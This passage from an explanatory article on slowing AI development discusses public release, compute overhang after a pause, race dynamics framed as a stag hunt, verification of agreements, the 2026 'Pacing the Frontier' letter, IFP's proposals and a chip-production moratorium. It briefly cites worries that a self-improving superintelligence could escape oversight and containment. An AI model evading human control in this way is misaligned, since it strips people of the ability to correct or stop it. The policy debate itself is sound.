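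Public release can also speed up the race, because rivals can use the model for their own research or train on its answers, which reduces the leader's advantage. The post calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of its position and suggests that developers could block requests for help with frontier AI research.

A company could also inform outsiders by publishing what its internal models can do and how much of its research they carry out. That would warn governments without giving attackers the model, but it wouldn't provide the tools. The post argues that access for selected outsiders has a similar weakness and misses most of the benefits of a public release.

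Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses the internal stage directly, because companies couldn't use a new model in their own AI research until the wait ended. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days. The post proposes going further once models can do nearly all AI research, by having companies release each model to the public before using it for that research.

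### When the held-back progress arrives at once

A pause on training large models doesn't necessarily stop progress in chips and training methods. When the pause ends, companies could apply all the improvements at once, and society would face a large jump in AI capabilities without having lived with the models in between. Researchers call this unused progress an *overhang*.

Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps halving every eight months because of better methods, and chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years. After a two-year pause, training that model would take one-eighth as much computing, and the same money would buy twice as much computing. A company with an unchanged budget could train as if it had 16 times the computing it had before the pause.

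The jump would probably be smaller. Carlsmith expects training methods to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Governments could also raise the limits in steps, with tests at each one. Carlsmith prefers this to a single long pause followed by an unrestricted race, since safety problems may recur with each more capable system. But raising the limits gradually requires the rules to survive until the last step, when the pressure to abandon them may be strongest.

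### Would rivals slow down together?

Many people describe the race between AI developers as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic, and gives an example with invented risks of human extinction:

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You race | 50%, if you win | 50% |
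| You hold back | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is racing, you reduce the risk by racing and winning. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few advantages would be worth that. Both sides would then prefer to hold back as long as they trusted each other to do the same. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because it will race anyway.

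Trusting an agreement requires some way to check compliance. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nearly all advanced chips depend on a few suppliers. Toner is sceptical of controls built into chips as a way to stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Work on better training methods is much harder to monitor, because a secret team can do it with relatively few chips. Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could still prevent anyone from building catastrophically dangerous systems for at least a few years if it controlled computing power and tightened the limits as methods improved.

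Deciding when development may continue is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety evidence and keep the company's secrets, much as aviation regulators do. An international body would employ people from rival countries, who might pass those secrets home. Sharing everything with every country involved would remove that concern, but the leading country would have to give up its lead.

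A pause could also create dangers. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse its power, and a country that used military superiority to enforce the rules might never give up that superiority. Authoritarian states could gain a lasting advantage if they continue while democracies slow down. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move the work into secret military programmes, and that a temporary ban might become permanent. These dangers grow with the length and reach of a pause, and they are a much weaker objection to a company briefly using its lead over competitors to slow down.

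### The 2026 proposals for slowing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing this progress, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

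The letter had 1,224 signatures soon after publication, according to Zvi, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similar concerns after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry may have to pace development to give society "enough time" to "harden".

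The signatories were only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by one count that Zvi cites. But it is unusual for senior researchers at competing companies to ask for a way to slow their own work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the letter understates the problem. He writes that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others at more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

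The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, assessed the letter's claims in a report and proposed 23 measures. It found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but less evidence that this speeds up progress overall. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

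IFP wants "pacing" to depend on thresholds. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing to other work, such as making models safer, strengthening society's defences or helping people use existing AI. Progress might still be faster than it is today. For example, if jumps as large as the one to Mythos Preview were about to happen every day, pacing could spread them out.

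Most of the 23 measures are preparations. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, rules that make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and a data centre built to show that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. These would be useful even if no one ever ordered a slowdown. IFP also wants to extend the American lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation. That would give American companies more time, but they would still have to agree to use it for safety. Extending the lead could also make China less willing to cooperate, although IFP recommends talks with China too.

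Others think these measures gain too little time. If open-weight models keep catching up within months, even perfect safety work at the leading companies protects the world only until someone else publishes an equally capable model without those protections. Some people therefore call for a *hardware moratorium*, a halt to the production of new AI chips for data centres. A factory for the most advanced chips would be hard to hide because it costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and needs machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes.

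A moratorium would probably gain more time than a delayed release, since it would slow every developer at once. But it would leave existing chips in use. If the computing needed for a dangerous system kept halving every eight months, a system that required eight of the world's largest clusters today would need one after two years. Bostrom warns that a very long pause could end with such systems running on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

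The economic cost would also be much larger than that of a delayed release. Scientists, weather forecasters and hospitals use the same kind of chips, and supporters of a moratorium accept that it could cause a recession. They argue that stopping will get harder as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. They are less sure about when production should resume. Without an answer, governments could not tell whether the delay was helping, and companies would have good reason to treat the moratorium as a permanent ban.
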